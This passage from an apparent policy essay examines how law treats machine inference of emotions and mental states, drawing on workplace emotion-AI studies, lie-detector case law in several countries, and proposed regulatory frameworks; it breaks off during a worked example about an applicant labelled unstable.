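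Colorado requires companies to get consent before they process sensitive data. But its definition covers neural data only when a company uses or intends to use it to identify people, so the law might not cover a headset that infers the mood of a customer whose name the company already knows. The law also excludes people acting as employees or job applicants. California's law covers employees and lets them limit how a company uses sensitive data to infer things about them, but it excludes anything "inferred from nonneural information". That would probably exclude a stress score that a company calculates from a pulse, and would certainly exclude an inference from emails.

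These statutes protect a kind of data, regardless of how accurate the inferences drawn from it are. As a result, whether they protect the same private information depends on which data reveals it. An employee in California has more control over an inaccurate reading of her mental state from a headset than over an accurate one from a language model that analyses her messages.

UNESCO took a wider approach in its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. The UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026) reports that more than 190 countries adopted it in November 2025, and that it protects neural data and other information that could reveal mental states. That wording could cover data on pulse or eye movements. But the Recommendation is not binding. UN News (2025) describes it as guidance that countries can use as a basis for their own policies.

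The UNESCO Recommendation also relies heavily on consent. According to Digital Watch's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*, it warns against monitoring employees' mental activity or productivity without their explicit consent. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* adds that consent must be free and informed, and that any use should be proportionate and based on scientific evidence. The Recommendation therefore includes a test of validity, but passing it would not justify monitoring someone who had no real choice.

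### People read each other all day

The most natural objection is that people already infer each other's feelings constantly, often correctly and without permission, and a law against doing so would be absurd. If a manager may notice the handler's red eyes, it is not obvious why the manager should be forbidden to read the handler's score.

One reply is that a manager notices a few people some of the time, while a wristband measures everyone all day. Another is that the inference can be secret, since passengers cannot tell what a station camera is inferring, whereas the handler can see his manager looking at him. Slaw's *Your Feelings, Their Profit* reports that Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, secretly tested Amazon software on passengers at several stations, looking for emotional responses that might help it sell advertising. Machines may also use signals that no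 person could see. Georgios Bouchagiar, whose article PYMNTS summarises, worries about police inferring emotional states that suspects are not yet conscious of.

A third difference is that a score stays on file, whereas the manager will probably forget the red eyes. *WELD* (2025) describes a dataset of workplace emotion that researchers built by running facial-expression sensing on one organisation's existing security infrastructure for several years. Workers did not have to wear or charge a device. If a company also keeps the video, better software could one day infer feelings from it that were undetectable when it was recorded.

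These replies are all sound, but most of them support remedies short of a ban. Requiring notice would deal with secrecy, and requiring deletion would deal with permanence. Scale is a reason to limit how much an employer may collect. But unequal power remains even when the monitoring is open, brief and confined to one person. The handler's friend may guess that his marriage is failing but can do little except help or gossip, whereas his manager controls his income.

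The inequality can be extreme. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of domestic workers in the UK, quotes a woman who saw a colleague slapped after their employer had watched the colleague on camera using her phone. The woman said she complied with her employer's demands out of fear. That employer used an ordinary camera and did not need to infer anyone's emotions, so the case is evidence about how people with power use accurate information of any kind.

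Unequal power also makes the objection weaker than it seems. A perceptive and vindictive manager can wrong his staff without software. The law tolerates perceptive managers because nobody could ban perceptiveness, not because they always use it harmlessly, but it could easily ban a wristband that makes the same inferences.

Prégent (2026), in *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies*, gives a reply that does not depend on employers. She imagines systems that reliably infer feelings in real time and considers how they would affect an apology. Someone who is still irritated but determined to make amends softens his voice and looks sorry, and in doing so commits himself to behaving better. If a device shows the other person that he is irritated, the apology may fail even though he meant it. Reassurance and politeness also depend on people being able to express more, or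 less, than they feel. Human readings of emotion leave room for this because people revise them, as in Prégent's example, "I thought she was angry but now she only seems tired".

She considers the objection that manners would adapt, as they have to other technologies. She answers that some practices would not survive the change, because their point is to let people commit themselves to an attitude before their feelings match it.

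This probably claims too much. Long-married couples can often tell when an apology is grudging, and many forgive each other anyway. If people knew that everyone's apologies contained some irritation, they might stop treating it as evidence of insincerity. Prégent's argument is stronger when institutions do the judging. A teacher who hides her frustration from a struggling pupil has done her job well, and a head teacher who marks her down for feeling it has misunderstood the job, even if the reading was accurate. Prégent therefore wants to keep such readings out of appraisals, disciplinary hearings and judgements of sincerity.

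### Care and teaching

Some relationships need accurate inference. A nurse should notice that a patient is frightened, and a teacher that a child is confused. If a machine could tell when a patient who cannot speak is in pain, keeping it off the ward would be cruel. Leiden University (2026), where Prégent wrote her thesis, says such technology could help detect neurological disorders earlier and help people who find emotions hard to recognise.

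Some workers also see benefits. In the survey by Corvite and colleagues, 30.6% thought emotion AI could lead to more support for their wellbeing, and 15.9% mentioned early detection of health problems. One participant with obsessive-compulsive disorder wrote that a system might spot a relapse before they did, allowing earlier action.

But that participant wanted to receive the information, and many of the others approved only if the employer used it kindly. A nurse has a duty to act in the patient's interest and usually loses nothing by doing so, whereas an employer who learns that a worker is close to burnout may find it cheaper to replace her. The harm-if-accurate argument can therefore justify forbidding the employer's inference while allowing the nurse's, even if the same software produces both.

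The argument cannot depend on everyone in a caring role being safe. Andalibi warns that emotion AI in medicine could reduce patients' influence over their own treatment. This could presumably happen if a doctor trusted the reading over what the patient said. The pregnant woman whom the healthcare aide described also dealt with patients, and her employer had a legitimate interest in how she treated them, but the employer could have observed that without inferring what she felt.

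### Consent

People may want a machine to infer their mental states. Someone who buys a wristband to manage panic attacks wrongs nobody, and a ban meant to protect her mind would restrict her control over it. *TrustmeWatcher* (2026), a similar research application for offices, predicts well-being and productivity from computer use and self-reports, and gives participants privacy controls and a dashboard of their own activity. Its developers nonetheless warn that unequal power at work can make consent less free.

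Only one of the six monitored workers Roemmich and colleagues interviewed, a call-centre worker, said his employer had asked for consent to emotion tracking. He said staff had to sign to keep their jobs, and that one colleague who would not sign willingly had to leave. The employer could still have produced signed forms as evidence of consent. One survey participant called employees' consent "largely illusory".

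Consent can fail even if the employer never threatens anyone. Suppose ten handlers have accurate stress scores of 10, 20, 30, up to 100, and each may choose whether to show the manager their score. The manager assumes that anyone who withholds a score has the average score of all those who withhold theirs.

1. If nobody shows a score, the manager assumes 55 for everyone. The five handlers with scores from 10 to 50 look better if they show theirs, so they do.
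2. The average of the remaining five is 80. The handlers with 60 and 70 now gain by showing their scores.
3. The average of the last three is 90, so the handler with 80 gives in, and then the one with 90.
4. Only the handler with 100 still keeps the score private, and the manager can work out what it is.

Economists call this unravelling. It would be less complete in a real workplace, because some calm people would refuse on principle to share their scores, so a refusal would reveal less about the others. But the process depends on the manager trusting the scores. If everybody knew that the wristband was useless, keeping a score private would reveal nothing. Accuracy therefore makes disclosure less voluntary, which is a good reason to stop employers from accepting scores that workers offer, as well as from demanding them.

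None of this applies to the woman with panic attacks, as long as the readings stay with her. The law can let her use the wristband and still forbid her employer or insurer from asking for the results.

### Laws that require detection

Some legislators require a form of mental-state inference instead of restricting it. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires anyone who offers one to have a protocol for "detecting and addressing suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm" that a user expresses to the companion. When the system detects such an expression, it must refer the user to a crisis service.

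California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, also requires a protocol that includes referring the user to a crisis service "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how often they made such referrals and on their protocols to "detect, remove, and respond to instances of suicidal ideation by users". They must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The reports may not identify users.

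If inferring a hidden mental state were always wrong, these laws would require companies to do wrong. Their wording partly avoids this problem, because under both laws the duty to refer a user to help depends on what the user *expresses*. Someone who types "I want to die" has disclosed the thought, so a chatbot that responds has not uncovered anything hidden.

The distinction between spotting explicit statements and inferring a mental state is harder to draw when people speak indirectly. A user who asks who would look after her dog, and then says goodbye at unusual length, may have expressed suicidal thoughts or may be going on holiday. A system that catches such cases is inferring a state from signs, and California's phrase about measuring suicidal ideation seems to describe this kind of inference more than the spotting of explicit statements. A company that wants to avoid lawsuits has a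 reason to look beyond what users plainly say.

The better defence of these laws is that they require the system to respond by giving the user a referral, which she can ignore. She loses little if the system is wrong, and the referral may save her life if it is right. Her employer and insurer don't need to find out. The same detector could harm her if the company used it to decide when she was lonely enough to buy a subscription, so a duty to detect needs a limit on what else the company may do with the result.

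## How bans on lie detectors were justified and how they lasted

The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work has applied only since 2025, too short a time to show how a ban on inferring mental states holds up, but restrictions on lie detectors have a longer history. An American court rejected evidence from an early lie detector in 1923, and courts and legislatures have since restricted the technology for reasons ranging from weak science to human dignity.

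### What a polygraph records

A polygraph records blood pressure, pulse, breathing and how well the skin conducts electricity, which changes with sweat. An examiner asks questions, compares the person's reactions and infers whether the answers are lies. This reverse inference has the same weakness as inferring anger from a scowl. A person's pulse can rise because they are lying and fear being caught, or because they are telling the truth and fear being disbelieved.

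Examiners try to solve this with control questions. In one standard example, the examiner asks a suspect whether he stole a watch and, for comparison, whether he ever took anything of value while at school. In theory, a thief reacts more strongly to the question about the watch, and an innocent man reacts more strongly to the question about school. But an innocent man who could lose his job or custody of his children also has good reason to react strongly to the question about the watch.

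The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) estimated the polygraph's accuracy from 57 studies. It concluded that polygraph tests could distinguish lies from truth about a specific incident "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection" when the people tested were not trained to beat them. Most of the studies used mock crimes, in which volunteers had little to lose, and the council thought accuracy in real investigations was almost certainly lower. It also cited evidence that truthful people from stigmatised groups may react in the way examiners expect of liars.

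The council expected further work on the technique to bring only modest improvements, because the bodily signals are inherently ambiguous. Almost a century of research supported this claim, which applies to the signals themselves as well as to current products.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The Department of Energy had asked for the review because it used polygraphs to screen its staff for spies. The council imagined screening 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, using a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. On such a test, a spy would appear more deceptive than a loyal employee 90% of the time. The council thought a real polygraph was unlikely to be that accurate.

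| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 |

On the strict setting, only one in 200 people who fail the test is a spy. On the lenient setting, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses most of the spies. To catch eight spies with no more than eight false alarms, a test would have to fail fewer than one in 1,000 loyal employees, but the strict setting fails 160 in 1,000.

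The National Research Council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. However, it thought they might still deter wrongdoing and prompt confessions, because these effects depend on what people believe about the test. The council found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is real. An employer can therefore benefit from an invalid test, and may keep using it even after learning that it is invalid.

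*Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2007) reports that in October 2006 the department stopped using polygraphs to screen applicants and employees without a specific cause. Some members of Congress had urged it to end such screening.

### The Employee Polygraph Protection Act

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers to request a lie detector test from an employee or applicant, to use or accept the results of one, or to punish anyone for refusing. The Act covers polygraphs, voice stress analysers and similar devices for judging honesty. An employer cannot avoid the ban by showing that its device works.

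Supporters of the Act argued that the tests were inaccurate and intrusive. The Act's official title mentions neither argument and gives its purpose only as preventing "the denial of employment opportunities", which true results can cause as well as false ones.

The main exemptions are:

- Federal, state and local governments may test their own employees.
- Some security firms may test applicants, and drug companies may test people who would have access to controlled drugs.
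- Other private employers may request a polygraph test while investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, if they reasonably suspect an employee who had access to the property.

The exemption for investigations fits the scientific evidence, since the National Research Council thought polygraphs were more accurate about specific incidents than in general screening. The other exemptions mostly allow screening, for which the evidence is weakest. The council reported that the great majority of US police departments used polygraphs to screen job applicants. Lawmakers seem to have made exemptions where security mattered most to them, whether or not polygraphs worked for those uses, much as the EU left police and border forces out of its ban.

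Both arguments for a ban help explain the conditions that private employers must meet even when an exemption applies. An employer may not dismiss someone on the result alone, which makes sense if the result could be wrong. An examiner also may not ask about religion, politics, union membership or sexual behaviour, where a correct inference could do the most harm.

The Act does not cover written honesty questionnaires, and some employers turned to those instead. The EU's ban excludes text, which leaves employers a similar alternative.

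### American courts

Edward Scheffer was an airman working undercover on drug investigations for the US Air Force. He gave a urine sample that tested positive for methamphetamine. A few days after giving the sample, he denied using drugs in a polygraph test, and the Air Force examiner saw no sign of deception. Scheffer wanted to use this result at his court-martial, but a military rule banned all polygraph evidence. He was convicted, and argued that the rule violated his right to present a defence.

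In *United States v. Scheffer*, the Supreme Court upheld the ban on polygraph evidence, and Justice Thomas (1998) gave three reasons for it. Scientists disagreed about whether polygraphs were reliable, with accuracy estimates ranging from 87% to little better than a coin toss. Jurors might also rely on the test instead of judging honesty themselves, and disputes about each test would distract from the trial. Eight of the nine justices accepted the point about reliability, but only four endorsed the other two.

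Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of the eight justices who upheld the ban on reliability grounds, doubted that a blanket ban was wise and thought that a later case might offer stronger grounds for admitting polygraph evidence. He also thought the government was inconsistent in using polygraphs for vital security decisions while stressing their inaccuracy in court. Thomas replied that those uses had less severe consequences than evidence in a criminal trial. Justice John Paul Stevens, the only dissenter, objected that the rule would exclude a polygraph result even if it were more reliable than the urine test.

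The Court decided only that the Constitution allowed such a ban. Other American courts remained free to admit polygraph evidence, and New Mexico generally did.

Judges took a similar approach to brain scans in *United States v. Semrau* (2012). Lorne Semrau, a psychologist accused of defrauding government health programmes, hired a company that used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, to test whether he was lying. One scan indicated he was truthful about one set of allegations, and another indicated he was deceptive about a second set. The company blamed fatigue and scanned him again about the second set, and the new result was favourable.

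A federal appeals court upheld the trial court's decision to exclude the evidence. Nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory, and Semrau was older than the people in the studies. The defense had also arranged the scans without telling the prosecutors, so Semrau risked little if the results were unfavorable. The magistrate judge who first considered the evidence had said that such scans might become admissible after further testing and wider scientific acceptance.

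### From dignity to worthlessness in Germany

Germany's Federal Court of Justice banned polygraphs from criminal proceedings in 1954, regardless of whether the accused consented or how well the device worked. It objected that a polygraph records unconscious bodily processes, so the accused cannot help answering. According to Gerhold, in *Der Einsatz von Lügendetektorsoftware im Strafprozess* (2020), the court considered this kind of insight into a person's soul a violation of human dignity. Judges could still consider blushing or sweating they saw in court. Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH (1977), cited the German ruling when it also banned polygraphs regardless of consent.

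Germany's Constitutional Court took a similar view in 1981, when a man facing life imprisonment asked for a lie detector test. It held that somebody under such pressure could not consent freely, and that even a test with 90% accuracy would give only an indication of the truth, which was not enough to justify so serious an intrusion. The legal scholar Jürgen Schwabe found this absurd because the court was protecting the man's dignity by denying him evidence that might have kept him out of prison.

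In BGH (1998), the Federal Court of Justice dropped its objection that polygraph tests violate human dignity, provided the person tested consents. A man convicted of sexually abusing a child had wanted a test to support his denial. The judges reasoned that dignity includes the freedom to decide for oneself, so the state should not invoke dignity to deny an accused person a chance to clear his name. They also relied on expert evidence that no bodily reaction is specific to lying, which meant that a polygraph gave no insight into the soul. Its weakness as a lie detector thus became a reason to consider it less offensive to dignity.

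The man still lost, because the judges found the polygraph worthless as evidence. They were especially critical of field studies that reported high accuracy. In one Canadian study, police had tested suspects in 402 cases, but the researchers could check the results in only 89. In 52 of those, the test had indicated guilt and the proof of guilt was a confession, but physical evidence confirmed the confession in only one case. A suspect who has just failed a polygraph may confess because of the result, even falsely, so the confession is poor evidence that the test was right.

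Another method tests whether a suspect recognises details that only the culprit should know, such as where the stolen watch had been. The judges also rejected its use at trial, because by then an innocent defendant has learned the details from the case against him.

The BGH said it could change its mind about control questions if enough data showed a close link between particular bodily reactions and lying, even if nobody could explain the link. But it also argued that a test's accuracy in a group is no evidence of whether one result is correct. That goes too far, since it would count against almost any statistical evidence. A court that demands certainty in the individual case can reject a lie detector however accurate it becomes.

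### Silence and liberty in India

Indian police had used polygraphs, brain-wave tests and the sedative sodium pentothal on suspects and witnesses without their consent. In 2010 the Supreme Court of India ruled in *Smt. Selvi & Ors. Versus State of Karnataka* that nobody may be forced to undergo any of the three. The government had defended them as a softer alternative to violent interrogation. Chief Justice Balakrishnan replied that it made no sense to replace one form of improper police behaviour with another.

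The court relied mainly on the constitutional right against self-incrimination. The government compared the tests to taking a DNA sample, which Indian law allows. Balakrishnan answered that the tests extract what a person knows and so take away the choice between speaking and staying silent. The court also held that forced testing violated personal liberty and mental privacy, even when the person faced no criminal charge.

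Unreliability was a further reason, since a doubtful result conflicts with the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt. But Balakrishnan also excluded the results of voluntary tests because people do not consciously control their responses, an objection that does not depend on accuracy. Police may still use a voluntary test to find other evidence, which a court can then admit.

In the United States, the government's wide use of polygraphs on its own staff had encouraged private employers to use them too. In the judgment, Balakrishnan feared that accepting lie detectors in Indian criminal cases could have the same effect.

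### If a detector became accurate

| Reason for the restriction | Example | Effect of an accurate detector |
|---|---|---|
| The results are unreliable | *Scheffer*, *Semrau*, Germany in 1998 | The reason would disappear |
| Jurors should judge honesty themselves | Four justices in *Scheffer* | The reason might become stronger, because jurors would defer to the machine more |
| The test reveals what a person cannot control | Germany in 1954 | The reason would remain, and the test would reveal more |
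| Nobody should have to incriminate themselves | India | Forced tests would remain illegal |
| Tests cost people jobs | Employee Polygraph Protection Act | The ban would remain, but employers would have a better case for repeal |

An accurate detector would weaken the German position more than the table suggests. The judges could no longer say that the device gave no insight into the soul. They could still rely on consent, but it would be a weaker safeguard because refusing an accurate test would look suspicious, just as withholding an accurate stress score would, even though the 1998 ruling forbids judges to hold a refusal against the accused.

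Gerhold argues that AI lie detectors that work from video and sound would be largely lawful in German trials if they performed as their developers hope. He thinks they intrude less than a polygraph because they need no wires and interpret only signs that a judge could also see or hear. But software that detects tiny movements no judge would notice is much closer to what the court objected to in 1954 than Gerhold allows.

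He also argues that such a detector could be useful alongside other evidence. If a psychologist is 70% sure that a statement is true and the software gives a probability of 85%, he calculates a combined probability of 93%. This assumes that their errors are independent. If the percentages are accuracy rates, it also assumes that true and false statements are equally common. If only one statement in five were true, the combined probability would be 77%.

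### What happened when methods and rules changed

Bans based on scientific invalidity have been reconsidered, though not always because the technology improved. For decades, American courts excluded polygraph evidence under a rule from a 1923 case that scientific evidence must be generally accepted by experts. In 1993 the Supreme Court gave federal judges more discretion over scientific evidence. Two federal appeals courts then dropped their blanket bans on polygraph evidence, while another reaffirmed its own. Polygraphs had not become much better, but the legal test had changed. Even without a blanket ban, judges could still exclude the evidence.

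In 1987 the highest military court reopened the question of polygraph evidence by ruling that defendants could try to show that a favourable result was reliable. The president responded in 1991 with the military rule at issue in Scheffer's case, which banned all polygraph evidence.

In Germany, new studies have had a limited effect. In 2010 the Federal Court of Justice held that its 1998 objections still applied in full (Putzke 2011, *Untersuchung mittels eines Polygraphen (Lügendetektor) als ungeeignetes Beweismittel*). Critics complained that the court had ignored newer research. Gerhold reports that a local court in Bautzen has admitted polygraphs in several cases since 2013, citing a field study with a reported accuracy of 98.5%. The Bautzen court also pointed out that judges accept psychologists' opinions on whether witnesses are credible, which it thought were no better supported. The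 Federal Court of Justice had already answered that kind of argument in 1998, saying that doubts about other tests do not make the polygraph any better.

This record only partly supports the worry that a ban based on invalidity will expire. The German finding that the polygraph was worthless survived a challenge after 12 years, despite newer studies. The dignity ban, which was supposed to hold whatever the science showed, lasted 44 years before the same court abandoned it for people who consent, so judges can change their minds about values as well as evidence. But the polygraph has improved so little that it is a poor test of what happens to a ban when a technology improves greatly.

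### Genetic information

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which restricts American employers' access to genetic information, is a clearer example of a law whose justification does not depend on the tests being unreliable. It has no exception for accurate tests, and it also covers family medical history, which an employer could learn without a laboratory test.

A case from a grocery warehouse near Atlanta shows that accuracy matters little under this law. Somebody kept leaving faeces on the premises, so the company compared two employees' DNA with the evidence. The test cleared both men and was never meant to reveal anything about their health, but in 2015 a federal court held that the company had broken the law by requesting their DNA.

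Congress wanted both to prevent discrimination and to reassure people that they could take genetic tests without risking their jobs. The second reason becomes stronger as tests improve, because people who avoid them out of fear miss more useful information. The same could be true of mental health. The woman who wears a wristband to manage her panic attacks may stop wearing it if her employer can obtain the readings, and the more accurate the wristband, the more she loses by stopping.

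The law shows that legislators can keep accurate information from employers without first arguing that it is unreliable. However, genes are not mental states, and an employer usually has less reason to know about a worker's genes than about whether the worker stole from the till.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of the court rulings concern evidence at trial. They did not stop American agencies from testing their own staff, and rules of evidence do not apply to a manager choosing a team leader. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act is therefore a closer precedent for a workplace ban than *Scheffer*.

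Lying is also easier to check than emotion. Investigators may later find a stolen watch in the house of someone who denied taking it, but no similar evidence can show that a claims handler was angry on Tuesday. If researchers struggled to establish the truth in polygraph cases, they will usually find it harder to establish what someone felt.

The largest difference is that a polygraph requires an examination. The person wears sensors and answers questions, so they know they are being tested. A law can require notice of the test, let the person stop it or ban it. A chatbot could infer the handler's mood from messages she writes for other reasons, without asking questions designed to reveal it or producing a separate report. She would have no separate test to refuse, and an inspector might find only an ordinary conversation.

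## Rules that use both arguments

Soon after the European Parliament voted for a broad ban on emotion recognition, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, accused the technology's critics of contradicting themselves. In *Is Mona Lisa Happy?* (2023), he complained that they sometimes call it shockingly invasive, because it reads people's feelings without permission, and at other times call it snake oil. He argued that the technology cannot violate privacy if it is ineffective, so one of the criticisms must be wrong.

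If Castro is right, no law can consistently rest on both the invalidity argument and the harm-if-accurate argument. Recital 44 would be incoherent, and so would several newer proposals that use both.

### Can a tool that fails invade privacy?

Most tools are right about some people and wrong about others, but Castro writes as if a tool either works or doesn't. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 workers are hiding serious distress. Software flags 30 of them and wrongly flags 95 of their colleagues. Only 24% of its flags are correct, so a critic could fairly say that it works badly, but it has still picked out 30 people who were hiding something. Their manager can't tell which 30 they are, but he can ask all 125 what is wrong. Some will feel they have to answer, like the pregnant healthcare worker whose employer complained about her mood.

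A false score can also do harm without revealing anything, as it did to the claims handler who lost her promotion. Monitoring can change behaviour whatever the software's output, because workers try to show the feelings their employer expects, which *From Regulation to Support* (2025) describes as additional emotional labour. Collecting the data can be intrusive too. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* combines the two views that Castro thinks are incompatible. It says that machines cannot infer anyone's true emotional state, and that gathering emotion data continuously, without meaningful consent, is an invasion of privacy. These claims are consistent if the gathering itself invades privacy.

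Part of the charge is correct. If a system's output has no connection with how people feel, it cannot also expose their feelings, and critics who claim both contradict themselves. The campaigners whom Sharma accuses of criti-hype are open to this objection. A weak connection still limits how much an employer can learn from any one report. Critics who give both reasons should therefore say whom each reason protects, and at what level of accuracy.

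Castro thinks the technology "frequently works but has many limitations", and he admits that a smile can mean anything from joy to veiled scepticism. If he is right, the technology can expose what some people feel and misjudge others, and critics fear both.

He would have government laboratories test the products or hold open competitions instead of a ban. That would help employers avoid bad products, but it would not help the handler whose score was right. *From Defense to Advocacy* (2026) calls this kind of problem the "accuracy trap". Privacy rules for credit reports, job screening and medical records typically focus on whether the data are accurate, so they can fail to address the harm when a company correctly infers an illness from a person's shopping and charges them more for insurance.

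### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a solution to this problem. They found that European data-protection law gives people some control over the data they supply but very little over what others conclude from it. For example, the Court of Justice has interpreted the law as letting an exam candidate check that the script is complete, but not challenge the examiner's reasoning.

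Their proposed right would apply to "high-risk inferences". An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages someone's reputation, or is likely to. It is also high-risk if it is hard to verify and used for an important decision. Before drawing such inferences on a large scale, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for them, why the inferences are relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

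The reliability requirement addresses the argument that such inferences are invalid. The acceptability requirement could rule out even a correct inference, because Wachter and Mittelstadt would weigh the damage to privacy or reputation against the expected benefit, and would not let the company do the weighing alone. An insurer might prove that it can detect desperate callers 90% of the time and still be unable to justify doing so.

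They also understand privacy more broadly than Castro does. In their view, it protects a person's identity, reputation and ability to present herself to others, so even a false score can violate it.

A German law that took effect in 2010 is a modest precedent for the idea. It required companies that calculated credit scores to use scientifically sound methods and relevant data, and forbade them to base a score on a person's address alone. The law is no longer in force.

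Under the proposal, people could also contest an inference after a company had drawn it. This works well for facts. If a company wrongly infers that Jessie doesn't own her home, she can show it the deeds. But if it predicts that Jade will default on a loan within five years, she can't prove otherwise. She can supply more information and argue, but Wachter and Mittelstadt would let the company keep its opinion, to preserve its freedom to make its own judgements. Most inferences about mental states are more like Jade's case than Jessie's, so requiring companies to justify an inference before using it matters more than letting people contest it afterwards.

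### Horiuchi's two sets of duties

Horiuchi, who distinguished the error pathway from the success pathway, addresses a different gap. An employer could get the same score about the same applicant from a headset or from her writing, but a law on brain data would cover only the headset. Horiuchi would therefore use one legal trigger for every source. The rules would apply whenever technology produces or materially shapes a score, label or other representation that somebody treats as evidence of how a person thinks, feels or is disposed to act, and that can be linked to an identifiable person.

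The rules would apply to a heart-rate reading only once somebody used it to infer anxiety, and they would not apply to a manager's unaided hunch. A vendor could not avoid the rules by renaming an anger score "engagement", and they would apply whether or not the score was accurate.

Organisations would then have two sets of duties:

- **Epistemic duties** concern the quality of the inference. They include testing its validity, disclosing uncertainty, checking how the system performs when people resist it, and letting people challenge the result.
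- **Intrusion-and-power duties** concern what an organisation may do even with a correct inference. They include limits on purpose and access, safeguards against manipulation, and a real chance to refuse.

These two sets correspond roughly to the two arguments, but Horiuchi applies both to every case. An organisation therefore cannot justify a secret inference by showing that it is well validated, or an invalid one by pointing to strong privacy controls.

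Seven questions determine how strict the duties are:

1. Does the trigger apply? If not, the rules don't apply either.
2. Does the system act on its inference without the person's consent, and with no independent human decision in between, in a way that could override their body, treatment, communication or an important choice? An implant that altered brain stimulation whenever it detected anger might do this.
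3. Is the inference, or its use, hidden from the person?
4. Does an organisation use it for a major decision, for instance about a job, a loan or an arrest?
5. Would refusing cost the person a great deal, because the organisation controls something important and offers no equivalent alternative?
6. Is there a special risk, such as a surgically implanted sensor, continuous monitoring, exposure of a sensitive attribute to others, or a vulnerable person?
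7. Could the system foreseeably make a serious error, when it intervenes, that would be hard to reverse?

A permitted practice falls into Tier 3, the strictest, if the answer to question 4, 5 or 7 is yes. Otherwise, it falls into Tier 2 if the answer to question 6 is yes, and Tier 1 if it is no. A mood diary that stays on the user's phone would be in Tier 1, where the provider mainly has to explain its limits, let the user delete the results and not pass them on by default. An app that tracked a patient's mood all day with her agreement would be in Tier 2. Its provider would also have to test it on different groups, ask her to renew her permission and let her pause it. A score that helped decide who got a job would be in Tier 3. The employer would need evidence for that particular use, independent review, a human with the power to overrule the score and, where feasible, an equivalent route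 for applicants that doesn't use the score.

Some practices would be presumptively prohibited, which means illegal unless the organisation proves that it qualifies for a narrow exception. A yes to question 2 is enough for this. So is a combination of three conditions:

- the inference is hidden, or refusing it would be very costly;
- it concerns a "core attribute", such as mental health, religion, political commitment, intention or a personality trait that reveals a vulnerability;
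- somebody uses it for a major decision or to exploit a weakness it has revealed.

None of the seven questions is about how accurate the system is. Higher accuracy helps an organisation meet its epistemic duties, but it does not by itself move a practice into a lower tier or lift a prohibition. This is how the model avoids the accuracy trap. The exact thresholds are less well supported, and Horiuchi describes them as a provisional legal design that has not been empirically validated.

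### The Validity Case

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, concentrate on the evidence. They would require an institution to write a "Validity Case" for each claim about people that it relies on in a consequential decision. The institution would have to:

- state the claim, the people and setting it covers, and its role in the decision;
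- show that the data and labels mean what the institution takes them to mean;
- examine rival explanations and missing information;
- explain why the evidence applies to these people in this setting;
- say what use the evidence justifies, after comparing benefits, harms and alternatives;
- name who must answer a challenge and who can correct a decision;
- say which changes would require a new assessment, and who can suspend use.

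In one example, an employer has a model that accurately predicted which past employees would stay for a year. It wants to reject applicants with low scores automatically, and its managers take a low score to mean that an applicant lacks diligence. The employer is claiming that the model can forecast who will stay, that low scorers lack diligence, and that rejecting them will improve recruitment. The model's accuracy supports only the first claim. Past employees may have left because of poor working conditions, and the employer doesn't know how the people it rejected would have done.

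Collecting more of the same data may not help. Mukundan and colleagues explain why with a formula. If *o* stands for everything the employer can observe and *z* for the hidden trait, then

p(*o*, *z*) = p(*o*) × q(*z* | *o*)

Here p(*o*) is how often each pattern of observations occurs, and q(*z* | *o*) is the probability of the trait given that pattern. The employer can learn p from its records, but not q. Suppose 200 past employees wrote gloomy posts and 100 of them resigned. One theory is that the people who resigned were emotionally unstable, and another is that they had bad managers. Both theories fit the records perfectly, and could still fit them with a million more employees. To choose between them, the employer needs different evidence, such as clinical interviews or a study of what happens when people change managers. Because the limit applies to one kind of data, it doesn't prove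 that no machine could ever identify the trait.

An assessor who examined the Validity Case could reach four findings:

| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | The institution must reformulate or withdraw it |
| The claim is meaningful but the evidence is too weak | The institution must find better evidence, narrow the use or not rely on the claim |
| The evidence supports a limited use | The institution may make only that use, with monitoring, if other laws allow it |
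| The evidence contradicts the claim, or a key assumption fails | The institution must suspend use and reconsider past decisions |

In the example, the employer would have to stop treating the score as a measure of diligence, including in the reasons it gives for decisions. It also could not reject people automatically until it had evidence about applicants and the effects of the policy.

The proposal draws on *Puttaswamy* (2017), in which India's Supreme Court held that the state must show that an intrusion on privacy is proportionate. Mukundan and colleagues would extend this reasoning to private companies whose decisions shape people's lives. They argue that a benefit that depends on an inference should count only as far as the evidence supports the inference. An employer that searches applicants' posts for signs of instability cannot claim the benefit of avoiding unstable employees if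 its software can't identify them. This reverses Castro's argument, because a tool that doesn't work has less to justify its intrusion on privacy.

Even a tool with strong validation must comply with other legal limits. But the Validity Case relies on those limits to determine when it is wrong to make an accurate inference, so it protects the stressed handler less directly than Horiuchi's prohibitions do. Mukundan and colleagues also warn that a completed template gives no assurance by itself, and that researchers still need to test whether the procedure improves decisions.

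### An applicant labelled unstable

Horiuchi uses the case of an employer that receives a score classifying an applicant as emotionally unstable, based on her writing and her old online posts. To see what accuracy changes, suppose that 1,000 people apply and 100 of them fit a sensible definition of instability. These figures are invented:

- At low accuracy, the software flags 40 of the 100 and 180 of the other 900, so 18% of its labels are correct.
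- At high accuracy, it flags 95 of the 100 and 9 of the others, so 91% are correct.

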